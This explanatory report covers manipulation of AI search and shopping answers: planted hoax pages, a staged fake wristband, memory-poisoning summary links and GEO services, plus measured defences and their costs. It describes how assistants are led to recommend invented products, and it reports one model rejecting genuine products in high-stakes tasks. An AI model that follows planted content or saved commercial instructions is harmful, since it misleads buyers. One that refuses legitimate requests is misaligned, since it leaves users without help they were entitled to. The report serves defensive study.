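A tester who supplies the sources can increase the number of false reviews from one to three, but a journalist investigating ChatGPT or Google usually can't see which pages the engine read or remove one of them. Most reports of manipulation on live products therefore consist of a false page and an answer that repeats it. These reports are valuable because they concern products people use, but they vary greatly in how much they prove. Four questions help to judge them.

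One question to ask about a report of manipulation is how many independent pages cover the topic. Many cover phones, but a question on an obscure subject may lead the engine to a single page. Another is whether the answer came back in repeated runs and on other engines. If a false answer appears in 10% of runs, a journalist who asks ten times has a 65% chance of seeing it at least once (1 − 0.9¹⁰), and the screenshot looks the same as if it appeared every time. It also matters whether the claim harmed anyone, which depends on how many people asked and what they did with the answer. The last question is how long the false answer lasted, and whether it would have lasted longer if no journalist had contacted the company.

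### The hot-dog champion

In early 2026, the BBC journalist Thomas Germain published an article on his personal website that ranked technology journalists by how well they eat hot dogs. He put himself first, citing a contest in South Dakota that never took place. In an interview for Scientific American's *The BBC tech journalist who achieved hot dog eating glory*, he said that Google and ChatGPT were repeating his ranking within 24 hours. Gizmodo's *You Can 'Hack' ChatGPT to Become the World's Best Anything* adds that Claude did not repeat it, or was slower to do so.

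The false answer therefore appeared on more than one engine, but not in every run. Germain said in On Point's *Is Google's new AI search killing the internet?* that some early answers included a warning that the article might be a joke. He then added a line to the article saying it was serious, and the warnings seemed to stop. He doesn't give the number of runs in either interview, so the success rate is unknown.

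Germain told On Point that the false answer lasted for weeks. This duration is hard to interpret, because Google's answer changed shortly after he contacted the company. eDiscovery Today's *He Set Out to Fool the AI Models. He Succeeded* (2026) found on 23 February that Gemini already described the page as satire, and when the On Point host asked Google live on 27 May, the answer described the story as a deliberate hoax. But Germain had also invented a ranking of traffic officers who hula-hoop, and Google's AI Overview was still repeating it when the Scientific American host searched for it during their interview. The correction seems to have fixed the answers about one famous page without stopping the method from working.

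A rival's failure is more informative about contested topics. Katie Notopoulos of Business Insider published a hot-dog ranking with herself in first place, but the engine she was trying to fool still named Germain. He thinks this was mainly because his BBC article and several blog posts had by then repeated his claim, even though the BBC article said it was false. A single page had been enough when no others covered the topic, but it failed once a handful of them did. This was one attempt by one person, so it's only weak evidence.

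### Why nobody's question is easy to answer falsely

Gizmodo found that Google's search-trend data for the hot-dog topic was a flat line. When almost nobody searches for something, almost nobody writes about it, and the engine has to build its answer from whatever it finds. In Luo and Chen's tests, an invented brand did better as its share of the pages grew. On a topic that almost nobody has written about, one page can be all the relevant evidence, and the model has learned nothing in training that contradicts it.

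This doesn't show that a blog post could make an unknown phone the answer to "best phone". The post would have to compete with established reviews, and phones and computers were the hardest category to fake in Luo and Chen's test. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) similarly found in *Generative Engine Optimization* that AI search favours big brands.

Many narrow questions can add up to a large audience. Google replied to Germain that nobody asks who the best hot-dog-eating journalist is, which is fair for that question but not for narrow questions as a group. To use invented figures, suppose buyers ask for the "best star projector" 10,000 times a month and a manipulator can change 1% of the answers, which is 100 answers. Buyers may also ask 50 narrower questions, such as which projector is quietest in a nursery, 20 times each per month. If the manipulator can change 60% of those answers, that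 is 600. A seller who can't win the broad question may do better by targeting the narrow ones.

It is unclear how many real questions have this little written about them. BGR's *You Can Easily Trick AI Chatbots Like ChatGPT And Gemini* calls such gaps data voids and reports Google's statement that about 15% of searches in 2025 had never been made before. But a newly worded search can still be about a well-covered topic. Nobody may ever have asked for the best phone for a left-handed beekeeper, yet the engine can turn that question into ordinary searches that match thousands of competing pages.

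Germain also found cases with higher stakes. According to Gizmodo, AI answers repeated a cannabis company's false claim that its gummies had no side effects. Answers about the best hair-transplant clinics in Turkey and the best gold IRA companies (which offer retirement accounts holding gold) drew on press releases from companies that ranked highly in those answers. The gummies are the clearest example of potential harm, because the claim is false whatever other sources the engine used. Whether the press releases changed the rankings is less clear, since a clinic that pays for publicity may also have many satisfied patients. To find out, a tester would need to see the answer the engine gives without the press release.

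### The wristband that CCTV invented

China Central Television (CCTV), the state broadcaster, devotes a gala every 15 March to exposing companies that cheat consumers. For the 2026 programme, an industry insider invented a wristband called the Apollo-9, which supposedly had "quantum entanglement sensing". China Media Project (2026) describes how he used software sold openly online to publish AI-written reviews by fictional customers and endorsements by fictional experts. A popular chatbot recommended the Apollo-9 within hours, and several platforms did so three days later.

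This case is more worrying than the hot dog one because many real companies sell smart health bracelets, so the invented one had competition. City News Service's *Faked Data Fools AI* reports that two models listed it when simply asked to recommend such bracelets. TechRepublic's *China Probe* reports that both ranked it among the top choices.

The broadcast did not name the chatbots, however, so nobody can repeat the test on the same products. The published accounts don't say on how many questions the method failed, and CCTV, which had commissioned the demonstration for a prime-time show, had little reason to broadcast failed attempts. China Media Project also places the story within a coordinated official campaign about the risks of AI. The result may still be true, and fixed-context tests suggest that it is quite possible, but the demonstration shows only that the method can succeed.

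Some evidence suggests that the false recommendation outlasted the demonstration. The Star's *When 'poisoned' AI chatbots recommend fake products to Chinese consumers* (2026) reported on 19 March that an unnamed chatbot had been recommending the wristband to users over the previous week. By then, news coverage had put the wristband's name on many more pages, which may have prolonged the effect, as it seems to have done for Germain.

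Nobody could buy an Apollo-9, so the direct harm was small. The agencies' work for paying clients is a more serious concern. One provider told CCTV that it had served more than 200 clients in a year, but the reports don't show how many made false claims or whether any buyer lost money.

### Ranking lists and forum posts

The maker of the star projector could publish a list of the ten best star projectors on its website and put its own model first. A visitor to the site would probably suspect bias. Germain points out that the AI answer can repeat the ranking without making clear that it came from the maker.

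He told Scientific American about a recent study in which, for about 44% of "best" questions, ChatGPT cited a list by a company that had ranked itself first. He did not name the study, so the figure is hard to check. BGR reports that Ahrefs, which sells marketing tools, asked ChatGPT for recommendations and found that it relied on blogs and online lists about 67% of the time. The Ahrefs researcher considered a third of these to be on low-authority sites. Both figures are second-hand, and the 67% seems to include independent reviewers' lists, so it doesn't measure self-promotion.

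Nearly 80% of the more than 1,000 blog posts that ChatGPT cited had been updated that year. BGR concludes that recency mattered more than anything else. Supporting that conclusion requires knowing what share of the posts ChatGPT did not cite had also been updated. If that share was also nearly 80%, recency made no difference.

Because these lists usually concern contested topics and the counts cover many questions, the counts are better evidence of a widespread practice than a single hoax is. But the counts come from one engine, and a citation doesn't show that the list determined the recommendation. The harm depends on what the list contains. A list may give accurate noise levels and prices for all ten projectors and still rank its author's product first, which is unlabeled advertising. Another may contain invented faults in rival models. A tester can tell the two apart by checking the facts,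 and can measure a list's influence by removing it while keeping the rest of the context the same.

Evidence about paid or staged forum posts is weaker. Fortune (2024) reports that Google changed its ranking between May and November 2023 to favour answers from ordinary people, and that spammers then put links in the places it favoured. Fortune's source was Lily Ray, the search specialist who later gave Germain the tip for his experiment. Her account shows that spammers respond quickly to ranking changes, but it concerns ordinary search before AI Overviews existed.

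The complaints 404 Media reported from Reddit moderators about peptide sellers are closer to the present problem, but they still rest on the moderators' judgement of why the sellers were posting. An enthusiastic post about a projector may come from its maker or from a happy customer, and the study by Meng and colleagues suggests that readers can't reliably tell which from the text. A convincing case would need proof of payment, the date of the post, and the AI's answers to the same questions before and after that date.

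### Links that change one person's assistant

Some AI assistants save facts about a user and use them in later conversations. Microsoft (2026) found companies trying to add themselves to these saved memories. A company's website has a button for getting an AI summary of the page. Clicking it opens the visitor's own assistant with the company's prewritten request to summarise the page and remember the company as a trustworthy source. If the assistant complies, it may favour the company weeks later, when the user has forgotten the click.

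Microsoft examined AI-related links in email traffic over 60 days and found 50 different requests of this kind from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance. All 31 were real businesses, and one sold security products, so fraudsters are not the only ones using the tactic.

These are counts of attempts, and Microsoft does not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the instruction, or how often a recommendation changed as a result. It found that the effect varied between assistants and over time, and in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported. Microsoft also sells protection against such attacks, which gives it a reason to stress the danger.

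Unlike a false web page, this manipulation doesn't need an empty topic, because the saved instruction can influence any later question about the company's field. It affects only the person who clicked, so a tester who repeats the question on a fresh account will find nothing wrong. The instruction can last until the user deletes it. Anyone investigating a buyer's complaint about a strange recommendation should therefore check that buyer's saved memories, then repeat the question on an account that has none.

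Microsoft calls the technique "AI Recommendation Poisoning", while Chinese media use the similar term "AI poisoning" for false content such as the Apollo-9 material, so statistics about one are not evidence about the other.

### How common manipulation is

None of these reports gives the share of shopping answers that manipulation has changed. Microsoft counted attempts without measuring their effect, and the studies of lists counted citations without checking whether the lists were honest. The range of targets seems to be widening. Caixin Global's *How Gamed AI Answers Can Lead Investors Astray* (2026) warned in August that false content could distort the advice of chatbots that investors now consult instead of company filings.

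Google told the BBC that its AI Overviews were "99% spam-free", according to BGR. This is the company's own figure, and an average can hide a serious problem in one area. Suppose that 2% of AI Overviews concern shopping and that half of all the Overviews containing spam are among them (invented figures). Then a quarter of shopping Overviews would contain spam:

0.01 × 0.5 ÷ 0.02 = 25%

A better estimate would start with a random sample of real shopping questions. The auditor would ask each one several times on several engines, then have people check who wrote the cited pages and whether their product claims are true. This would give the share of answers that relied on false pages, but not the number of recommendations those pages had changed. Google has since added AI answers to the wording of its spam policies and calls the change a clarification, according to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation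 Sparks New Spam Crackdown*. Germain told On Point that he found someone else using his method that same day.

### What the GEO trade sells

China Media Project, citing the news site Sixth Tone, reports that a three-month subscription to a GEO service in China costs between 3,600 and 32,800 yuan (about $520 to $4,765). The provider with 200 clients guaranteed a top-three place on any AI platform. Such a guarantee is hard to check because answers vary from run to run and the provider can choose which one to show the client.

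According to the blogger aritang, the same provider's manager told CCTV that AI models update weekly and that his firm therefore has to keep publishing new content. If he is right, a planted recommendation fades unless someone maintains it. But he sells subscriptions, so he has a financial interest in the claim.

Estimates of the GEO market's size differ widely. The research firm iiMedia put the Chinese market at 34.9 billion yuan ($5.1 billion) in 2025 and forecast $13.6 billion for 2026, according to Yicai Global's *China's Annual CCTV Consumer Rights Show Uncovers AI Ad Tricks*. Caixin Global cites another firm, Global Info Research, which forecasts that the market will grow by 33% a year to reach $7.3 billion in 2031. That implies about $1.8 billion in 2026, so iiMedia's forecast for China alone is almost eight times as large. The two firms must be counting different things, and neither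 figure measures how much of the spending pays for deception.

Western agencies make large claims too. Evan Bailyn, who runs the agency First Page Sage, told the Wall Street Journal that about 44% of his clients' referral traffic now comes from AI, according to FloorDaily's *Search Engines Favor GEO over SEO* (2026). Even if this vendor's figure about its own clients is accurate, it is weak evidence of what the agency achieved, because chatbot use was growing quickly at the same time. BGR cites an estimate by Similarweb, which sells traffic data, that chatbots sent websites more than 230 million visits a month in 2025, four times as many as before.

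At least one seller has concluded the opposite. The Wall Street Journal's *A Billion-Dollar Question Hangs Over the New AI Search Marketing Industry* quotes the founder of Lorelight, a GEO tool, who stopped believing the tool could help companies rank higher in AI answers. Lorelight's data supported familiar SEO advice, such as appearing in respected publications. This is one person's experience with one product, but he had a financial reason to believe the tool worked.

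### What one website gained

*Disentangling Answer Engine Optimization from Platform Growth* (Watanabe and Nakayashiki, 2026) is the most careful public measurement of returns. Both researchers work for Glasp, a web-highlighting service with hundreds of thousands of question-and-answer pages about YouTube videos. In January 2026, Glasp rewrote titles as questions, put short answers at the top of pages, merged duplicate addresses, and created pages that AI crawlers had requested but not found. It left the rest of the site unchanged, which gave the researchers a comparison group.

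The same data can produce very different success stories.

| Way of counting visits from ChatGPT | Growth |
|---|---|
| Whole site, lowest day in January to best day in May | 38.2-fold |
| Changed pages, January to May | 6.1-fold |
| Whole site, January to May | 5.7-fold |
| Unchanged pages, January to May | 3.5-fold |
| Changed pages relative to unchanged pages | 1.75-fold |
| Jump in January, allowing for the earlier trend | 1.82-fold |

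The numbers in the first three rows are accurate, and an agency could advertise any of them, but the unchanged pages suggest that most of the growth would have happened anyway. The last row is the researchers' main estimate, with a 95% interval from 1.31 to 2.54.

Even that estimate may be due to chance. As a placebo test, the researchers looked for a jump or drop at various dates in the second half of 2025, before Glasp made the changes. The largest was a factor of about 1.9, slightly more than the real estimate. Roughly one placebo date in six produced a change at least as large as the one in January (p = 0.16).

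One reason is that the comparison group was unstable. In the monthly figures, the ratio of visits to the two groups of pages doubled between July and October 2025, before any of the changes, mostly because visits to the comparison pages fell by 39%. Such a drop can easily make the other pages look successful. Glasp also added new pages as part of the programme, so some of the gain may come from having more pages instead of better ones. On the other hand, if the changes improved the whole site's standing with ChatGPT, the comparison pages also benefited and the estimate is too low.

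The Glasp study covers a single site that used ordinary GEO, so it doesn't show how much a dishonest seller would gain. It also measured visits, not sales. Martinez found only one other production study worth discussing. That study reported 20% more traffic than a control group, but it gave too little detail about the groups and the statistical uncertainty to support a general estimate.

Watanabe and Nakayashiki suggest rewriting a random subset of the eligible pages next time and leaving the others unchanged. Any GEO agency with a large client could do the same, which would show the client what effect the rewriting had.

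## Choosing defences and counting their costs

The operator of an answer engine can change which pages the model reads, their order and the instructions that accompany them, which a journalist usually can't. Each of these changes could stop an invented projector from being recommended, but could also exclude a real one. An engine that recommended nothing would have an attack success rate of zero, so tests of any defence also need to measure how much it harms honest sellers and their customers. Researchers have measured attack success far more often than this harm.

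### Refusing to read some sites

The bluntest defence is to ignore sites where anyone can post. Zhang and colleagues tried this on Co-STORM, one of the deep-research agents they had attacked with planted comments. They blocked eight platforms, including Reddit, YouTube and Wikipedia, and reran all 176 questions. The agent never reads comments planted on blocked platforms, so they can't affect its report.

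Co-STORM did not search more to make up for the missing sites, so it read 10.2 pages per question instead of 12.5. A judge model's average rating of the reports fell only from 4.30 to 4.26 out of 5. Zhang and colleagues caution that such ratings mostly reflect writing quality. A report can still read well without the only forum thread about a humming motor. Counting how many known product flaws the reports mention with and without the block would be more informative.

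The loss could be larger on other engines. User-generated pages held the top position for more than half of the Chinese shopping questions in FORGE, and the startups in Sharma's study appeared more often on Perplexity when Reddit users had mentioned them. A fixed list of platforms also misses anonymous blogs, which a manipulator can set up in an afternoon. Blocking is probably easier to justify for questions about drug doses than for questions about whether a projector hums, for which other customers may be the best source.

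An engine could instead keep these sites and screen each text for signs of manipulation. Zhang and colleagues calculate that having a model check every user-generated snippet would increase the number of model calls by 7% to 11%, and checking every page would increase it by 33% to 61%. They did not test how well a model would recognise the planted text. Models did poorly in the fake-review study by Meng and colleagues, which is a reason to doubt that they would recognise it well.

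Measuring perplexity, which is how poorly a simple model predicts a text, takes less computation. Zhang and colleagues compared 300 snippets containing planted text with 300 genuine ones of similar length. Given one of each, their three detectors picked out the planted one 62% to 68% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, but only by treating the more fluent snippet as suspicious. The usual filter removes less fluent text, so it would have kept the planted snippets and removed real users' posts.

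Li, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *When Optimization Becomes Manipulation*, found that a perplexity filter worked no better on whole pages. They used seven GEO methods to rewrite pages without changing the facts. Answers used the rewritten page as a source in 50.3% of cases without a defence and 50.0% with the filter. Perplexity filters are still worth running against garbled optimised strings, but they offer almost no protection against readable prose.

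### Changing the order of the pages

Because models favour pages near the top of the context, an engine can try to put more trustworthy pages there. Luo and Chen lowered FORGE's fooled rate from 50.4% to 42.1% by putting editorial sites first, commercial sites next and user-generated sites last, keeping the search engine's order within each group.

Across 1,350 cases on six open-weights models, that net change came from 219 answers that stopped recommending the invented brand under the new order and 106 that started. Some of the altered pages were editorial or commercial, and sorting moved those up. A manipulator who knew the rule could plant the brand in a shop listing instead of a forum.

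The rule relies on a hand-made list of 63 domains and treats every unknown site as commercial. A newly registered "review site" run by the projector's maker would therefore rank above a forum thread full of customer complaints. Luo and Chen point out that re-ranking itself, unlike a filter, discards no legitimate recommendation, but a model that reads the pages in a different order may name different real brands. Small brands that people discuss mainly on forums seem most likely to drop out.

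Li and colleagues trained a ranker to recognise the rewriting. Their defence, GEO Defender, adds a small trainable part to an existing ranking model. For each training question, it uses an original page, a rewritten version of that page and another relevant page. The method converts the ranker's scores into shares that add up to 1 across the candidates, and then measures how training has moved each page:

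shift = log(share after training ÷ share before training)

If a rewritten page's share falls from 30% to 10%, its shift is log(1/3), or about −1.1. Training pushes the rewritten page's shift below those of both ordinary pages. Another term keeps the ordinary pages' shifts close together, so that the ranker doesn't demote the rewritten page by sharply promoting one of them.

Training on 36 cases, from three rewriting methods, was enough for a large effect. The researchers then tested the defence on 616 cases covering all seven methods. Each case had ten candidate pages, one of them rewritten, and five of the ten reached the answering model. With GPT-5.5 writing the answers, the new ranker alone cut use of the rewritten page from 45.5% to 10.1%. The other pages were used 98.8% as much as in answers written without any rewritten page, compared with 89.7% when there was no defence.

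It is hard to define what counts as an attack, because the rewritten pages contained no false claims, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that malicious and ordinary optimisation differ in intent, not in method. An honest projector maker who follows common GEO advice could therefore produce the kind of page this ranker is trained to demote. Li and colleagues measured the ranker's side effects on untouched pages, but not on pages rewritten by honest sellers.

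A neutral defence would give a rewritten page the same chance of use as the original. If answers use three of the ten candidates on average (an invented figure), a typical page has a 30% chance of use. Cutting a rewritten page's chance to 10% would therefore remove more than an unfair advantage and penalise the seller for rewriting. That might discourage rewriting contests in which five sellers all pay to stay where they were. But the penalty is the same whether a seller added a true noise level or a false one, so it does not improve the truthfulness effect.

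### Requiring sources to agree

Often only a few pages support a false brand, so one possible defence is to require support from more pages. Luo and Chen tested a filter that removes a recommended brand unless its name appears in at least a set number of the ten pages. The invented brand appeared in exactly three.

| Pages required | Invented brand caught | Real brands lost |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2% | 49% |
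| 4 | 90% | 63% |
| 5 | 91% | 74% |

The filter works at a threshold of four pages because the experimenters planted only three. The operator of a real engine wouldn't know how many pages a manipulator had planted, and a fourth page would both get the brand past the filter and strengthen the attack. The fake brands that passed even at a threshold of five can't have appeared on enough pages, so they must have passed because of mistakes in matching names.

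Many real products would also fail this test because they lack wide support. Ten pages about restaurants promoted about nine different ones, so few restaurants could appear on four pages. This would presumably hurt small sellers most, while a phone from a major brand would pass easily.

Counting pages also doesn't test whether different people wrote them. Chen and colleagues argue that engines should trace where a claim began, check that its sources are independent and follow citations back to their origin. Their results support this, because prompts and safety training mostly target instructions, and forged agreement contains no instructions. But they didn't build or test such a check. Gemini 2.5 Pro rejected identical copies once a note identified their common source, which suggests that this information would help some models if an engine could obtain it.

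Graph-based re-ranking tries to capture these relations automatically. Li and colleagues describe GRADA, a 2025 method, as re-ranking candidate pages by how they relate to one another, and say that such defences are based on the assumption that an attack involves false claims, embedded instructions or an answer chosen by the attacker. FORGE's pages do contain a false claim, but everything except the brand name is genuine, so comparing whole texts would reveal little. Conversely, three planted reviews that support one another could look better connected than a single customer's true complaint. Anyone adopting such a method for shopping should test it on both cases.

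### Telling the model to be sceptical

Adding a warning to the model's instructions costs almost nothing, but two research teams got opposite results. Luo and Chen told models to be sceptical of unfamiliar brands without endorsements from several independent sources, and to give them less weight or leave them out. The rate at which models were fooled rose by an average of 10.5 percentage points across twelve models.

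| Model | Fooled rate, usual prompt | Fooled rate, sceptical prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40% | 84% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 48% | 80% |
| GPT-5.4 | 21% | 51% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 13% | 44% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50% | 53% |
| o4-mini | 28% | 30% |
| Six open-weights models, average | 52% | 49% |

In SearchGEO, Chen and colleagues gave three models a longer warning based on guidance from the software-security organisation OWASP. It included a five-tier ranking of evidence types, instructions to check whether a site was authentic and to require two or three independent sources for a claim, and a caution that any retrieved page might be hostile. All three models then recommended fewer invented products. The last two columns show averages across the three visible attacks (forged authority, consensus and citation chain).

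| Model | All attacks, no warning | All attacks, warning | Visible attacks, no warning | Visible attacks, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 31.4% | 24.6% | 55.3% | 49.2% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 20.1% | 12.9% | 39.4% | 25.8% |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 17.4% | 6.1% | 33.3% | 12.1% |

Gemini 3 Flash is in both tests, so the choice of models can't explain the conflict. The planted pages probably explain part of it. FORGE's invented brand was on three pages with real web addresses, which often gave it more apparent support than the real brands had. Following the instruction to look for support could therefore lead a model to keep it. SearchGEO's forgeries were on invented domains, so a model can detect them by checking the site.

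The results for individual attacks fit this explanation fairly well. On Gemini 3 Flash, the warning cut the success rate of hidden false facts from 18.2% to zero and that of synthetic consensus from 72.7% to 54.5%. The success rate of the citation chain, which offers both apparent authority and apparent confirmation, stayed about the same (65.9% and 68.2%).

Luo and Chen instead attribute the harm to the instruction drawing the model's attention to a name it would otherwise have ignored. They note that the harm was greatest for phones and computers, where the fooled rate rose by 32 points. That is consistent with their account, but the rate for restaurants was already so high that it could hardly rise.

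The scoring may also have contributed to the increase. A model told to be sceptical might name the brand only to explain leaving it out, and FORGE would count that as a success for the manipulator because it checks only whether the name appears. Luo and Chen checked for such mentions only in the main test, where models had no sceptical instruction. For Gemini 3 Flash, fooled answers rose from 30 to about 99 out of 225, so about 69 would have to be such mentions to explain the whole increase. That seems unlikely, but someone could check it in an afternoon by reading the answers.

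The SearchGEO agents could search again, which may also have helped. Running both prompts on both sets of pages, and scoring the results the same way, would show which of these differences matter. Until then, a team shouldn't assume that a warning that worked on one engine is harmless on another.

A warning can also appear to work because it makes the model use less evidence of every kind. When Li and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a fixed safety prompt, its use of the rewritten page fell from 45.5% to 36.4%. Its use of the other pages fell from 89.7% to 71.7% of the clean level. Both fell by about a fifth, so the prompt did not help GPT-5.5 distinguish the rewritten page from the others.

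The second half of GEO Defender is a more elaborate prompt containing notes on how to use sources. A model writes the notes by comparing answers that resisted the rewritten page with answers that didn't, and includes examples of good pages that look suspicious. Used alone with GPT-5.5, the notes cut use of the rewritten page to 10.4%, about as much as the new ranker did, but they also cut use of the other pages to 78.0%.

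Together, the ranker and the notes reduced use of the rewritten page to 5.0%. If they had failed independently, the figure would have been about 2.3%, so pages that get past one defence are more likely to get past the other. Adding the notes to the ranker also reduced use of genuine pages from 98.8% to 86.7%. A product team might reasonably use only the ranker, if it could solve the problem of honest sellers who rewrite their pages.

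The software around the model can matter as much as the prompt. Chen and colleagues repeated their attacks with the default setup of OpenClaw, an open-source AI assistant. The success rate of forged authority rose from 27.3% to 59.1% on Gemini 3 Flash but fell from 22.7% to 11.4% on DeepSeek V4 Flash. They did not identify which part of the setup was responsible. Testing the model alone therefore can't replace testing the finished product.

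### When a safe model rejects real products

Claude Sonnet 4.6 had a perfect record in SearchGEO's main test, but such caution can hurt honest sellers. Chen and colleagues asked Claude and GPT-5.4-mini to recommend OpenClaw add-ons for ten high-stakes tasks, first with genuine search results and then with three planted pages promoting an invented add-on.

| Search results | Outcome | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | GPT-5.4-mini |
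|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine | Denied that OpenClaw or its add-ons were real or safe | 8 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Genuine | Gave no useful answer | 10 of 10 | 0 of 10 |
| Three planted pages | Recommended the invented add-on | 0 of 10 | 10 of 10 |

Ranking the models by lowest attack success would put Claude first, and ranking them by helpfulness on genuine results would put GPT first. Neither model distinguished real add-ons from invented ones, since Claude rejected both and GPT accepted both. GPT even gave someone who asked about the invented add-on the exact command to install it.

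Claude's rejections seem to depend on the stakes. In four of the tasks, the researchers replaced an action with a read-only version, such as a summary of flight prices instead of automatic booking. Claude then stopped denying that OpenClaw was legitimate, though it still gave no useful answer in three of the four. It also didn't reject any real product in eleven questions about another agent and ordinary developer tools. So the 80% rejection rate for OpenClaw can't be generalised to all unfamiliar products. With only ten tasks, the true rate for OpenClaw itself could plausibly be anywhere from about 45% to 97%.

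SearchGEO's test of the security warning has the same gap. It counted only recommendations of invented products, so a warning that also made agents reject real ones would have looked just as successful. A fair test would pair each invented projector with a real but equally obscure one and report how often agents recommend each. It would need far more than ten cases, because detecting a drop from 50% to 45% in recommendations of real products takes about 1,560 independent cases per condition.

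### Filtering the finished answer

An engine can also let the model write freely and remove suspicious brands afterwards. Luo and Chen asked six open-weights models for recommendations without giving them any pages, then deleted from their later answers every brand the models had not named the first time. This removed the invented brand 95% of the time, but it also removed 68% of the real brands. The buyer is left with products the model already learned about in training, which makes the search nearly pointless. This filter would remove most of Sharma's startups, which ChatGPT never recommended without searching.

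To see what such rates mean in practice, suppose that an engine makes 1,000 recommendations and that 5% of them are fake. There are 50 fakes and 950 honest products. Applying FORGE's average rates gives:

| Filter | Fakes stopped | Fakes left | Honest products lost | Honest products left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name on at least four pages | 45 | 5 | 599 | 351 |
| Name in the model's own earlier list | 48 | 2 | 646 | 304 |

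The page-count filter lowers the share of fakes among the remaining recommendations from 5% to 1.4%. But it removes about 13 honest products for every fake it stops, and a buyer who asked for five projectors would get about two. Some of the products counted as honest may not be, because FORGE establishes only that their brands exist, not that their claims are true.

The trade depends heavily on how common fakes are. If p is the share of fakes, the number of honest products lost for each fake stopped is

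0.63 × (1 − p) ÷ (0.90 × p)

which is 69 when 1% of recommendations are fake, 13 at 5% and 2.8 at 20%. An engine could therefore limit the filter to the products where fakes are most common and most harmful. If 100 of the 1,000 recommendations were for supplements and 20 of those were fake, filtering only the supplements would stop 18 fakes and lose about 50 honest products. Operators would need to know the rate for each kind of product, and no published study has measured it.

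The losses also affect buyers and sellers differently. A buyer who never sees one honest projector may be happy with another, so the count overstates the harm to buyers. Nothing offsets the loss for the missing projector's seller, who may never learn why it disappeared.

Zhang and colleagues tested whether manipulated reports look different overall. They compared each successfully manipulated report with the one the same agent wrote for the same question without planted text. The similarity was 0.86 to 0.89, where 1 means identical. Clean reports on different questions about the same topic scored only 0.72 to 0.80, so manipulation did not visibly change the reports overall.

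This is to be expected when a manipulator adds one product to an otherwise normal report. Comparing two clean reports on the *same* question would have been stricter, because agents vary from run to run. Even if the method could detect the difference, it would be of little use, because an engine under attack has no clean report for comparison.

### Showing the evidence to the buyer

The answer could keep a doubtful product and state where the claim comes from: "The maker calls the motor silent, and we found no independent test." Chen and colleagues recommend showing the origin of evidence, and want engines to do so on cheap plans as well as expensive ones, because cheaper models may be easier to manipulate. They did not test how buyers respond. The statement would have to be in the answer itself, because few people click through to the sources.

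An engine would have to word such a label carefully. In the earlier example, if it labelled every recommendation that the four-page filter would have removed, it would label 644 of the 1,000, and 45 of those would be fake. A labelled product would be five times as likely to be fake as an unlabelled one (7.0% against 1.4%), yet 93% of labelled products would still be real. The engine could accurately label them "mentioned on few sites", but calling them "possible fake" would damage hundreds of honest sellers.

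A label doesn't automatically improve the trade-off, either. If it makes buyers avoid 30% of the labelled products at random, honest sellers still lose about 13 sales for each fake sale it prevents. The ratio improves only if someone uses the label to find out more. The buyer could look for complaints, or the engine could do so by searching again when support is thin, before it recommends the projector. That would at least give an honest newcomer a second look, but in this example the engine would have to search again for almost two-thirds of its recommendations, which would make answers slower and more expensive.

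## Deciding what to forbid and enforcing it

GEO Defender, the ranker that Li and colleagues trained, demotes a rewritten page whether the seller added a true noise level or a false one. A rule can be more selective because it can depend on what the seller did, such as whether a real customer wrote the review or who paid for it. Such a rule requires deciding which conduct to forbid and proving that a seller engaged in it.

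### Four tests for a seller's page

Martinez proposes four tests and counts a page as legitimate optimisation only if it passes all of them:

- The facts and their qualifications stay true when the seller rewrites the page.
- Readers can verify the statistics, reviews and references.
- The page informs its readers and gives the model no hidden commands.
- The seller discloses its commercial interest and doesn't invent faults in competing products.

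None of the tests depends on whether the seller wanted to influence the answer, since every seller does. Fluent writing doesn't count in a page's favour.

Nestaas and colleagues, who hid commands on web pages in 2024, point to a harder case, in which a page calls its product "best and cheapest" and may sway a model without breaking any SEO rule. Under Martinez's tests, "cheapest" is a factual claim, and the page fails if a rival charges less. "Best" is an opinion, so on the maker's own page it passes all four tests however strongly it affects the model. That seems right for a rule about sellers, who have always praised their goods, but it means the engine has to give a maker's praise little weight.

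The first test misses some omissions because it compares a page with its earlier version. A projector maker who deletes the sentence about the humming motor fails for removing a qualification, but one who never mentioned the hum passes with an identical page. This gap matters because, in the SafeGEO experiment, leaving the flaw out of a plain page helped a product about as much as denying it. A regulator could close the gap by comparing the page with what the seller knows from returns and complaints.

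The tests give these results for four common cases:

| Case | Facts true | Evidence real | No hidden commands | Interest disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise level from an independent laboratory, on the maker's site | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Maker's own list of the ten best projectors | Depends on the entries | Depends on whether anyone tested them | Pass | Pass only if the list names its author |
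| Forum question that the maker asks and answers from two accounts | May pass | Fail if the answer describes a customer's experience | Pass | Fail |
| Fake review | May pass | Fail | Pass | Fail |

Even the laboratory figure, "32 decibels at three metres", becomes misleading if the maker drops the distance in a rewrite. In the forum case, every statement about the projector can be accurate, yet readers and engines still treat one seller as two strangers. Likewise, a fake review can be accurate about a silent motor even though the reviewer doesn't exist.

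All four cases pass the test about hidden commands. Plain hidden commands also rarely succeeded against the 2026 models, so a policy that banned only prompt injection would miss most of the tactics that now work.

### Content written only for AI engines

CUHK Business School's *Can you truly trust AI recommendations?* describes a study in which Liao Chenxi and two co-authors examine what they call synthetic content. Companies publish this text to make AI models associate their product with a buyer's question, and it is not particularly aimed at human readers. The school's examples include the staged forum question and a brand's covert top-ten list. The researchers treat fake reviews as a separate problem.

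Liao and her co-authors built a game-theoretic model in which a firm, an AI engine and consumers each respond to what the others do. The firm's product is either good or poor. Good products tend to attract genuine praise, while poor ones need synthetic content to get noticed. The engine can't tell the two kinds of content apart and recommends any product with enough favourable text. Consumers then check the product elsewhere before buying. If they discover synthetic content, they think less of the product, whatever its real quality.

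In this model, a complete ban on synthetic content can hurt consumers because such content helps them find good products that have no genuine praise yet. Allowing it does more harm than good when the poor products are very bad, but it can benefit the market when they are only mediocre.

A simplified example with invented figures shows what the result depends on. Suppose that half of the unknown projectors using synthetic content are good and leave each buyer $10 better off, while the other half leave each buyer $20 worse off. Nobody would find any of them without the content. If checking stops a share s of the bad purchases, the average result for each interested buyer is

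½ × 10 − ½ × (1 − s) × 20

which is positive only if checking stops more than half of the bad purchases. If the worse projectors cost a buyer only $5, the average is positive even when nobody checks.

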